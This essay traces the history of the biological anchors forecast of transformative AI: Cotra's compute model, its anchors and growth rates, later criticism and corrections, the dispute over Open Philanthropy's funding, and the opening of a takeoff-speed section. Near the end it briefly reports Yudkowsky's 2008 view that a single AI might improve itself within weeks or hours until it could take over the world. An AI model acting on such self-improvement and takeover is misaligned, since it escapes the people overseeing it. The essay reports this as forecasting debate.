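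Tom Davidson, also at the foundation, tried to estimate when AGI might arrive using almost no knowledge of AI technology. His *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) treats each year of research since 1956 as an attempt to build AGI with an unknown chance of success. If the first year had a probability *p* of succeeding, then after *n* years of failure the probability for the next year is 1/(*n* + 1/*p*), which falls slightly with each failure. With *p* at 1 in 300 and 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364, and the chance of success by the end of 2036 is about 4%. Davidson also counted attempts by research effort and by compute. Both had been growing quickly, so the coming years contained more attempts, which raised the probability. His central estimate for 2036 was about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

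Davidson chose 2036 partly to let readers compare his result with Karnofsky's. This did not change his probabilities, but it is a documented case of a funder's earlier statement setting the question for a later forecast. Cotra used Davidson's method as a check on her own, along with studies by him and another colleague, David Roodman, of whether economic history rules out explosive growth. She also compared her model with Grace's 2016 survey and found the two broadly in line, although she took the answers' sensitivity to wording as a sign that respondents hadn't thought very hard.

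### From a brain to a training run

One advantage of forecasting from compute is that it can be measured. Cotra told Filan that no one agrees on what to measure for the more obvious method, which is to plot what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and now, and extend the line. She had heard people argue that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and had a thousand years to go, and that it had solved vision, hearing and language and had a couple of years to go.

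In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when someone could afford that much. She counted AI as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times faster, doubling in about two and a half years instead of 25. She also assumed that copies of one trained model would cause this growth. Transformative AI could arrive earlier than she estimated if a collection of specialised systems had the same effect, or later if developers had enough compute but lacked suitable data.

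Cotra's calculation begins with the size of the model. Human designs are often worse than natural ones. For example, a camera is bulkier than an eye and captures less detail, and a solar panel converts sunlight more efficiently than a leaf but costs far more to make. To account for this, Cotra added a couple of orders of magnitude to the size of the brain, then subtracted one because a transformative model might not need all of a person's abilities. The resulting model was ten times as large as the brain and performed 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per "subjective second", or second of work at human speed.

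She then estimated that the model would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She based this on the usual ratio of computation to parameters in large neural networks. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them needs more data.

The formula for the neural network anchors combines these quantities:

training compute = *F* × *H* × *KP*<sup>*α*</sup>

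*F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *P* is the number of parameters, and *KP*<sup>*α*</sup> is the number of data points needed to train them. *H*, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds each data point takes. In a worked example, Cotra set *K* at 1,700 and *α* at 0.8, so a model with 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters needs about 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> data points. If each data point takes a subjective year, training takes about 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP.

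Cotra took the relation between parameters and data mainly from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who had tested language models with up to a billion parameters. GPT-3 soon extended the pattern to 175 billion, but the transformative model Cotra envisioned would still be about 1,700 times larger, so she put wide error bars on the relation.

### The horizon length

The horizon length is how long a model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model gets feedback after every word. A program playing StarCraft may play for ten minutes before the game is won or lost, and a student may work on a problem for an hour before checking the answer. In natural selection, feedback takes most of an animal's life. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

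She argues for a long horizon on the grounds that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. Natural selection probably improved the ability to learn over many generations, each lasting months or years. It might take about as long to tell which of two nearly identical models was the better learner.

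Cotra tested this idea on a smaller problem, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed a one-hour horizon, a network with 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> parameters and 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. That cost would explain why no one had built such a model, but this is weak evidence for the idea because there could be many other reasons.

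There were also good arguments for a short horizon. Human approval can stand in for distant consequences, as when adults praise children for brushing their teeth. A long task may break down into short steps of reasoning that a model can learn separately. Some long-term skills may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about 20 minutes.

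In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fraction *q* of the training data has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on from one second up to 32 years. Lowering *q* from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much compute. No one had measured anything like *q*. Cotra said that differing intuitions about the horizon were an important cause of disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

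### The anchors and their weights

Cotra did not choose a single horizon. She divided the range into short, medium and long, and treated each as a separate hypothesis. She added three more that use biology differently, which made six anchors in all:

| Anchor | What training would require | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does while growing up, adjusted for less efficient algorithms | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
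| Short horizon | A network of about brain size, with feedback after about 32 seconds | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network of about brain size, with feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | A network of about brain size, with feedback after about a year | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
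| Evolution | The computation done by all animals' brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

Later accounts sometimes give other figures. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* mentions five anchors and puts the evolution anchor at 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP.

The lifetime anchor is closest to the older tradition. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft. Cotra raised the median estimate to 10<sup>27</sup> because she thought existing algorithms learned less efficiently than people, and then to 10<sup>28</sup> because a transformative model that needed much less training compute would probably exist already. She gave the anchor little weight, since models had always needed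 far more experience than people to learn the same task.

The genome anchor is based on the fact that evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. A model with that few parameters would need far less data, but it would also have to do millions of operations per parameter at each step, compared with between one and 100 in ordinary networks. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a model quickly. Her video game example also counted against the anchor, because under it the game-learning model would have cost only about $2 million, and someone would probably have built it already.

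The weights add up to 90%. The other 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the model. Cotra gradually reduced this share to 3% by 2100 to allow for breakthroughs that would make one of the anchors sufficient.

Cotra told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part. She had first weighted the anchors equally, which gave a similar probability to her final weights for the first 30 years but a much larger difference over the first five or ten. Her judgement therefore had the most effect on the probability of early arrival, which the foundation cared about most.

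Cotra also adjusted the same part of the forecast using an assumption about markets. She reasoned that if a million dollars had been enough to train a transformative model, someone would almost certainly have done it already, but that if it took $30 billion, it was no surprise that no one had. She reduced the probabilities between those amounts, with larger reductions for smaller amounts. People who expected transformative AI within about five years complained that this nearly ruled out their view in advance, and she partly agreed. The adjustment is reasonable for very small sums, but it assumes that someone with the money would also have known what to build.

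### When someone could afford it

To turn compute requirements into dates, Cotra forecast hardware prices, how much someone would spend on a training run, and algorithmic progress. For hardware, she assumed the price of a given amount of compute would halve about every two and a half years. Performance per dollar had improved by about 12 orders of magnitude in 75 years. She guessed it would improve by another six over the following 80, since chipmakers seemed to be running out of easy gains.

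She expected spending to keep doubling every few months for about five years, then every couple of years until it reached 1% of GDP, or roughly a trillion dollars, around 2050. Some readers found a trillion dollars absurdly high, while others thought it far below what transformative AI would be worth.

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, stopping each one when it matched the performance of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which meant that the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also had a 2013 study by Katja Grace of progress in six areas of computing, which she did not examine in detail. Paul Christiano, one of the foundation's technical advisers, thought it implied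 halving times between 13 and 36 months.

Cotra then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured, because researchers can directly optimise a model for a narrow test such as image recognition, but no one could yet measure progress on a transformative model. Astral Codex Ten puts the resulting rate at about 30% a year, or a halving time of about 32 months, twice as long as Hernandez and Brown had found. Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

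A simplified example shows how the parts fit together. GPT-3 had taken about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. If a transformative model needed 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, a little above the medium horizon anchor, the gap would be 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra's model, it gains 0.556 orders of magnitude each year (log<sub>10</sub> 3.6). At that rate, the gap would close in about 22 years, in 2042.

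Cotra's own median was about a decade later, probably because growth in her model slowed after the first few years. If spending instead doubles and hardware prices halve every two and a half years, while algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows only about 2.3-fold a year and the gap takes 34 years to close. The full model gave a median of 2053, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a plain-language summary on his blog, gave the results as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The first figure has the same date and almost the same threshold as his 2016 statement. The spreadsheet Cotra used during her interview put the 2036 figure at about 20%, well above the threshold. The figure fell to 12% when she removed all algorithmic progress and rose to 25% when she let spending double every year.

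### Review and release

The project grew out of discussions with Christiano and Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, but Cotra warned readers not to attribute her conclusions to either of them. OpenAI's research also contributed heavily to Open Philanthropy's forecast, which used Kaplan's scaling results and Hernandez and Brown's efficiency data.

Discussion changed at least one of Cotra's judgements. She was at first inclined to think that long-horizon tasks would account for most of the cost of training, even if they made up only 1% or 10% of the data, but after reflection and further conversations she became very uncertain. This probably moved her forecast to an earlier date, since long horizons need much more compute. According to Karnofsky, technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and some thought that Cotra's horizons were still too long.

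Cotra posted the report on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020. In her post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said she had written most of it before July and had not yet fully incorporated the feedback since then. She asked for more comments and said the report might contain errors. She also asked readers not to share it widely in simplified form, for instance by posting its graphs on Twitter, because it did not represent the foundation's institutional view. She continued to receive written comments after publication, including Roodman's *Comments on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2021).

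Cotra gave Filan two reasons for leaving the report as a draft. She was burned out after working on it for so long, and publishing it officially would have meant more changes and consultation. Some people she respected also worried that a polished report would attract the technology industry's attention and encourage investment in making AI more capable. Cotra was not fully convinced by this. But researchers rarely hold back from formal publication because the wrong readers might believe the result, and a funder trying to reduce AI risk has much more reason to worry about that than a university does.

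The foundation could organise a more formal review when it wanted one. Davidson's 2021 report on explosive economic growth came with links to reviews by several economists, including his exchanges with sceptical reviewers. The informality of Cotra's report was therefore a choice about that document rather than simply the foundation's usual practice.

The draft contains some slips that a careful referee would probably have caught. In the video game calculation, Cotra's printed formula uses 10<sup>11</sup> as the number of parameters, which would make the answer about 17 times too large, but the total she gives is right for 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> parameters. She also writes that the long horizon range starts at about nine hours, but the median she gives for it implies a start of nearly two weeks. Neither slip seems to have affected her results.

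### What suited a funder and what a journal might have resisted

Explicit weights are useful to an organisation whose staff disagree. Someone who thought the evolution anchor absurd could set its weight to zero and see how the forecast date changed, without rejecting the whole report. Cotra supplied a spreadsheet that anyone could edit, and conservative and aggressive versions of her own forecast. The research organisation Ought connected the model to its forecasting platform, Elicit, so readers could also see the values other people would choose.

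A probability for every year is also useful to a funder, who can compare the chance of arrival by 2036 with the threshold for a grant programme. But Cotra's distribution left out much of the uncertainty about hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Although her estimate of the compute required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, she used a single value per year for each of these three trends.

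No journal considered the report, so how one would have responded is conjecture. The report's length, 169 pages by the count in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, would have been a problem. Cotra's weights would probably have been a bigger one, because they were one analyst's judgement. A journal had published Grace's surveys, which also consisted of opinion, but Grace and her colleagues had collected it from hundreds of researchers by a fixed procedure. Cotra also freely admitted that she had made up the limits on future algorithmic progress with almost nothing to go on. Referees might well have asked her to remove such numbers, but a funder needed them, because without them it would still have had to decide how much to spend on AI risk.

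Referees might also have questioned how Cotra divided her time. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any of the model's other main components. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, most of her time went into the distribution of compute requirements. Her readers had similar priorities, and she told Filan that almost all the criticism she received was about which anchors deserved more weight.

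This was a natural choice when the anchors differed by 13 orders of magnitude and the amount of computation the search required was the new part of the theory. But an error in a growth rate compounds. Over 30 years, the rate Hernandez and Brown measured would have produced more than 2,000 times as much algorithmic progress as the slower rate Cotra adopted. In the simplified case with slower growth in spending and hardware, using their rate would by itself have brought the date forward by about eight years. A referee could have asked Cotra to show the effect of a wider range of rates, but could not have asked for much more evidence from the literature, because Grace's 2013 study was the only other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress that Cotra knew of.

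## How the biological anchors forecast was criticised, used and corrected, 2020 to 2026

Readers reviewed Cotra's draft on forums and blogs for years after she posted it. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, and Karnofsky answered that month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Scott Alexander reviewed their dispute on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in February 2022. Two months later Jennifer Lin wrote *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, which later won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. The foundation had close ties to that movement.

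These reviewers chose their own topics, and no editor could make Cotra respond or ask someone to check the parts that everyone had skipped. The foundation organised its reviewers more carefully for Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds, which extended her model. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* is a form in which one reviewer recorded which sections they had read and how they understood the central approach. They had closely read the summaries, a mathematical description and two technical sections, and had skimmed the rest. A form like this at least lets an author see which parts have had little scrutiny.

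### The objection to the anchors

Yudkowsky wrote his criticism as a series of imaginary conversations, starting with one in which Hans Moravec predicts in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky's central objection was that the computation in brains or in evolution has no known relation to the computation that engineers will need, because they will build AI in a different way. If so, Cotra could learn very little about the date from the anchors, whatever weights she gave them. He also thought her dates were too late. If existing methods would take until 2050, he expected researchers to find a better approach before then, and he doubted that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent such a change.

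He supported the objection with "Platt's Law", the tendency of forecasters to put AI about 30 years away whenever they are writing. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives some of the dates. Moravec's 1988 forecast was 22 years ahead, and his revised 1999 forecast, for 2040, was 41 years ahead. In about 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted AGI for the late 2020s. Cotra's rounded median was exactly 30 years ahead. The law fits these forecasts only loosely, and Kurzweil and Legg may still prove about right. Karnofsky did not think the comparison undermined Cotra's report much.

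The link between biology and engineering depends on Cotra's comparisons of natural and artificial designs, such as the eye and the camera. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at CHAI, an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, defended this approach as the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others that people had tried. But on their own, the comparisons are a handful of suggestive cases, and the written support for them was an eight-page document. To trust them more, the researcher wanted an exact rule for choosing what to measure, more examples, and the exercise repeated with human designs from 1950 or 2000, to see whether the gap between nature and engineering changes at a similar rate in different fields.

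In a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judged that events had mostly favoured Cotra's assumptions. Progress had come largely from more compute, and no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had replaced deep learning. The nearest candidate was the discovery, around 2024, that models do better when they use more computation on each answer, but Alexander didn't think this was large enough to count. He did credit Yudkowsky with being right about the direction of the forecast's error.

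Alexander also defended the anchors by arguing that the strange ones made little difference. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, so a model with only a brain-sized network and a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. This answers complaints about the genome and evolution anchors, but Yudkowsky's objection applied to the brain anchor too. Alexander then argued that METR's measurements had ruled out the shortest horizon, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds. But METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long a model acts before it gets feedback in training. A model might learn to do long tasks from training with quick feedback, so METR's results are at most indirect evidence about Cotra's horizons.

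### A bound on the date

Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the model. In Karnofsky's reading, Cotra had estimated when the methods of 2020 would probably be enough to produce transformative AI, without assuming that it would come from those methods. He took her estimate as a rough upper bound on the date, because transformative AI could arrive sooner with a better method. He used the model to inform his timeline but did not adopt its output as his timeline.

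Treating the model as an upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive makes it easier to defend, since an early arrival would not refute it. It also makes the model less useful for the foundation's decision, because a grantmaker who wants to know the chance of transformative AI by 2036 learns little from an argument that it will probably come by 2050 or 2060. Cotra did give probabilities for the early years, but those depended most on her own weights and adjustments.

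Lin questioned whether the model gave an upper limit at all. The evolution anchor seems to give one because a search of that size has already produced human intelligence once. But to repeat the search, researchers would have to specify a range of designs that includes one capable of becoming AGI, and search that range efficiently. Lin argued that no one knows how to do this, so even 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP might not be enough. She also gave reasons to doubt that the architectures of 2022 would scale to AGI. Both arguments point towards later dates than Cotra's, whereas Yudkowsky's point towards earlier ones.

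### The growth rates

The blogger nostalgebraist thought that Cotra's elaborate model added little to the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, someone will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Astral Codex Ten judged the main criticism misplaced but said the remark about algorithmic progress had identified the part of the model that failed.

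Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought that Cotra's fixed values for hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency should have been probability distributions that changed over time, and that the model was overconfident without them. He also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had, though he had two more years of data than she did.

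In 2022, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, lists her revised probabilities as 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. In her original spreadsheet, the figure for 2036 was about 20%. She made the revision before ChatGPT was released, and attributed most of it to further thought and conversation rather than to events in the world.

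John Crox recalculated the forecast in 2025 using Davidson's extended version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research and had put full automation of the economy at around 2040. Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's newer measurements. Astral Codex Ten gives the measured growth in effective compute as 10.7-fold a year, which combines 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with a threefold gain from better algorithms, compared with Cotra's 30%.

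Alexander says Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but this appears to be a slip, since he gives the same figure for the measured growth in physical compute alone. Davidson's original settings imply about 2.5-fold, which also fits Cotra's result better. At that rate, the growth from 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP in the simplified example takes 30 years instead of 22 and ends in 2050, her rounded median.

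The measured rates shorten the same example considerably:

| Growth rates used | Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to grow by 12 orders of magnitude | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 1.9× | 1.3× | 2.5× | 30 | 2050 |
| Measured physical compute only | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| Measured algorithms only | 1.9× | 3.0× | 5.7× | 16 | 2036 |
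| Both measured | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

Alexander wrote that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. In the example, that correction shortens the wait by 14 years, but correcting physical compute alone shortens it by 12. Alexander considered Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and hardware prices impressively accurate, and noted that they had ignored companies' tendency to run training for longer. These smaller errors were all in the same direction and compounded every year.

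The example also leaves out Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. For the medium horizon anchor, she assumed that better algorithms could reduce the compute requirement by a factor of 1,000 at most. At a threefold gain each year, they would have reached that limit in 2026. Hardware and spending would have to supply the other nine orders of magnitude, which would take until 2036 even at the measured rate. To get a forecast of 2032, someone would have had to both correct her growth rates and raise a limit for which she had almost no evidence.

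Crox also cut the training requirement from 10<sup>36</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> effective FLOP. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which suggested that full automation was closer than Davidson had thought. The new growth rates alone moved Davidson's date from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Together they gave late 2028, so about half of the correction came from measured trends and the rest from Crox's own estimate of what existing AI could do. After allowing for a slowdown in spending and comparing several scenarios, he settled on about 2030.

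This split supports a criticism in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to Alexander. The reply argues that Yudkowsky's point about method still stands, because the hard part of the forecast was estimating how much compute AGI needs, and Cotra got that seriously wrong. Crox had to change that estimate by almost four orders of magnitude, and did so without using biology.

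The growth rates are also still in dispute. If algorithms had improved since 2020 at the top of MIRI's range, 60-fold a year, the example would have put transformative AI in 2025. AI had not transformed the economy by then, so either that rate does not apply to the whole period or transformative AI needs more than 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP.

No one has yet shown that Cotra's date of 2050 was wrong. The forecaster Matthew Barnett reminded Yudkowsky how demanding her definition of transformative AI was, and gave a median of around 2045 for AI that meets it. The case against Cotra's date is based on the measured growth rates and on newer forecasts, several of which are for easier milestones.

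### Whether other reviewers would have caught the error

More reviewers would not necessarily have moved the date in the right direction. Lin argued for later dates, and so did Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed Davidson's report and posted the review with Davidson's encouragement. Kannegieter gave five independent arguments for lengthening the timeline, when the growth rates in Davidson's model were already too low. nostalgebraist saw that little evidence supported the forecast's rate of algorithmic progress, but concluded that readers should trust the forecast less, not that the rate was too low.

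A referee with statistical training might have made Hobbhahn's point in 2020 and asked for a range of rates. If physical compute grew 1.9-fold a year, the halving times of 13 to 36 months that Christiano had inferred from Grace's 2013 study would put the end of the simplified example between 2041 and 2051. Cotra's readers would have seen that a neglected input could move the date by a decade, and she would probably have given more weight to early arrival. But no rate in the studies she cited would have brought the date to 2032.

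The forecast lacked information about how quickly language models were becoming more efficient. Astral Codex Ten explains that estimates of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task. Researchers at AI companies may have had a better idea of the rate for language models, but there is no public record of Amodei or anyone else telling Cotra that her rate was too slow.

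A commenter on Alexander's retrospective suggested that social pressure might have already determined roughly what date would seem reasonable, and that Cotra might have offset a faster rate of algorithmic progress by adjusting something else. The commenter suspected the motivated thinking that most people do, not deceit. Alexander answered that looking into the details had made him doubt this, because Cotra had used the only relevant study of machine learning and had little freedom to choose another number. The commenter replied that her 2022 revision contained about five changes that shortened her timeline, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra could therefore have reached an earlier date in 2020 by changing other assumptions. This shows that social pressure could have affected her forecast, but not that it did, and she made her revision before ChatGPT changed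 the general mood.

### The dispute over grants and public opinion

In December 2025 Yudkowsky asked people connected with Open Philanthropy to correct his account of its history. He believed that before ChatGPT the foundation had been committed to a median forecast of at least 30 years until AGI and a chance of at most 10% that AI would ruin humanity, and that these views had controlled its funding. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented the foundation's outlook and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to reflect it. He wanted to know whether anyone with a shorter timeline had been able to direct substantial grants or had had the foundation's reputation behind them, and evidence that staff had merely tolerated other opinions would not change his mind.

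The former CHAI researcher largely agreed with him about what the foundation believed. A median of about 30 years was a fair summary of the organisation's view in 2020, if one had to assign it a single view, though it hid a lot of variation. Karnofsky pointed to his 2021 writing, in which he gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036, and said he could sympathise with someone who put the 2036 figure as high as 50%. By December 2025 he thought transformative AI was more likely than not to arrive by about 2031.

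Yudkowsky had made the same charge against effective altruists in Oxford, but the documentary evidence there is against him. The philosopher Toby Ord had kept the results of a 2017 exercise in which eight staff members at the Future of Humanity Institute drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The philosopher William MacAskill added his impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra had forecast in her report.

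Several people replied that the median had not determined the grants. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks. Many staff believed grants could do more good if AI came soon, so they concentrated on that case even if they thought it less likely. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement as an example. Karnofsky wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions, since many of them wanted less spending on policy and more pressure to give money away quickly.

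These are recollections by people with reasons to defend the foundation or its approach, but they are consistent with the 2016 statement and with what Cotra told Filan about the foundation's interest in early arrival. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought a funder who believes AI is probably decades away, and pays for research just in case, will get papers that do more harm than good. He attributed this partly to who gets funded and partly to researchers knowing what the funder wants to hear, but did not estimate how much each contributed. Nobody in the discussion cited a grant that the foundation had refused or reduced because the applicant expected AI too soon.

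The former CHAI researcher gave one piece of evidence that staff had tried to avoid this kind of influence. Someone from the foundation had declined to give the researcher their opinion on a question because they didn't want grantees to adapt to the foundation's beliefs. The researcher had found this frustrating. Yudkowsky remembered the opposite treatment. Both memories may be accurate, since different staff could have behaved differently. The researcher also accepted that some grantees may have conformed anyway.

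Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by people who advised the foundation or worked closely with it. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. This is an anonymous memory of a private event, but it resembles the worry about publishing a polished version of Cotra's report. If such caution was common, the foundation's public forecasts would have looked later than its private ones, even if no one had changed a number.

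Some of the other claims in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* are weaker. One participant repeated a rumour that the foundation kept its distance from MIRI after academics dismissed MIRI as cranks. That would concern MIRI's reputation more than its timeline. Yudkowsky said that when the foundation ran a contest for essays challenging its views on AI, all the prize money went to arguments for later dates and lower risk. Another commenter replied that this was a single contest, which the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had started and the foundation took over after FTX collapsed.

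Yudkowsky also suspected that forecasters hired with the foundation's money could tell which answers it would welcome. But in 2022 superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million, while Cotra had predicted a $1 billion run by 2025. If they were trying to agree with the foundation, they were far off. Yudkowsky answered that they might have sensed that the foundation would accept disagreement only if it pointed to later dates. That addition makes his theory very hard to test, because it then fits almost any sceptical forecast.

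The foundation published Davidson's report, which gave earlier dates, two months after ChatGPT came out, but it probably had not waited for short timelines to become respectable. Someone who had worked on the engineering of Davidson's model said that the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, that Davidson spent the following year on feedback and checks, and that the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT came out.

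### Deference and shared communities

The former CHAI researcher agreed that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy's timeline, but thought this was because its staff had a reputation for thinking well, not because they controlled money. The researcher saw the same deference among Yudkowsky's followers, and thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had worked in Oxford, described Cotra's report and others like it as earnest attempts to reason in public. He conceded that it complicated matters that the reports came from a large funder, but considered this secondary. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest, but complained that they had not realised how hard it is to form a view of timelines that is independent of what funders and friends like to hear.

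Reputation and money are hard to separate here, because the foundation could afford to have Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson spend months or years on these questions, and their long, careful reports helped earn the reputation. Readers who deferred to Cotra because no one else had produced anything as thorough were still indirectly influenced by the foundation's budget.

Ahmed and colleagues studied what they call the AI safety epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They traced how it sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company and keep reading the community's research there. New money can enlarge the community quickly, as FTX's charitable fund did in 2022. Most of the public review of Cotra's report took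 place on these forums or in a prize contest, among people who already thought the arrival of transformative AI was an important question. The community also included Yudkowsky and Lin, who criticised Cotra's date from opposite sides. Ahmed and colleagues describe how beliefs and careers can reinforce each other, but they do not measure the effect on any forecast.

Convergence Analysis warns that similar forecasts may partly reflect information cascades, in which each person relies on what others have already said. Cotra seems to have influenced other forecasters' methods more than their dates. Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, both kept her approach of comparing the compute needed for AGI with the compute available. Daniel Kokotajlo once argued that everyone should derive their timeline from some variation on her model. He recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing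 each value to the one he believed, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come first and the numbers afterwards. Kokotajlo agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions, but said that working with the spreadsheet had changed his.

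## Takeoff speed: from online debate to growth models, 2008 to 2026

### A debate in prose

Cotra's model ended when someone could afford to train transformative AI, and it ignored any help that weaker AI might give researchers before then. People had been arguing about such help long before 2020. In a 1965 paper, the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The machines it designed could then design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He offered no way to calculate how long each round would take, which determines the speed of a takeoff.

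In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated takeoff speed with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might, within weeks or even hours, improve itself enough to be able to take over the world. Hanson expected something more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view as many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, with each technology helping them invent others.

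Both men argued mainly by analogy. Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could build cities. Hanson pointed to the history of economic growth. In an article for *IEEE Spectrum* that year, he suggested that another transition like the last two could make the world economy double every week to month instead of about every 15 years. He and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than about whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else.

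A blog suited the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky because they didn't have to write papers, satisfy referees or agree on what would settle the question. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects their posts and runs to more than 700 pages. Its concluding part opens with Hanson's "What Core Argument?", followed by Yudkowsky's "What I Think, If Not Why". They debated again in person in 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. A writer on the economics blog Econlib agreed with Hanson that change would be gradual and decentralised, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all, arguing that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination.

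The e-book also includes *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report in which Yudkowsky recast the argument as a question about returns on investment. He asked how much a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, and whether that gain shrinks with each round. He presented this as an open problem and didn't produce a forecast from it. Later models tried to answer a similar question with data.

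### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

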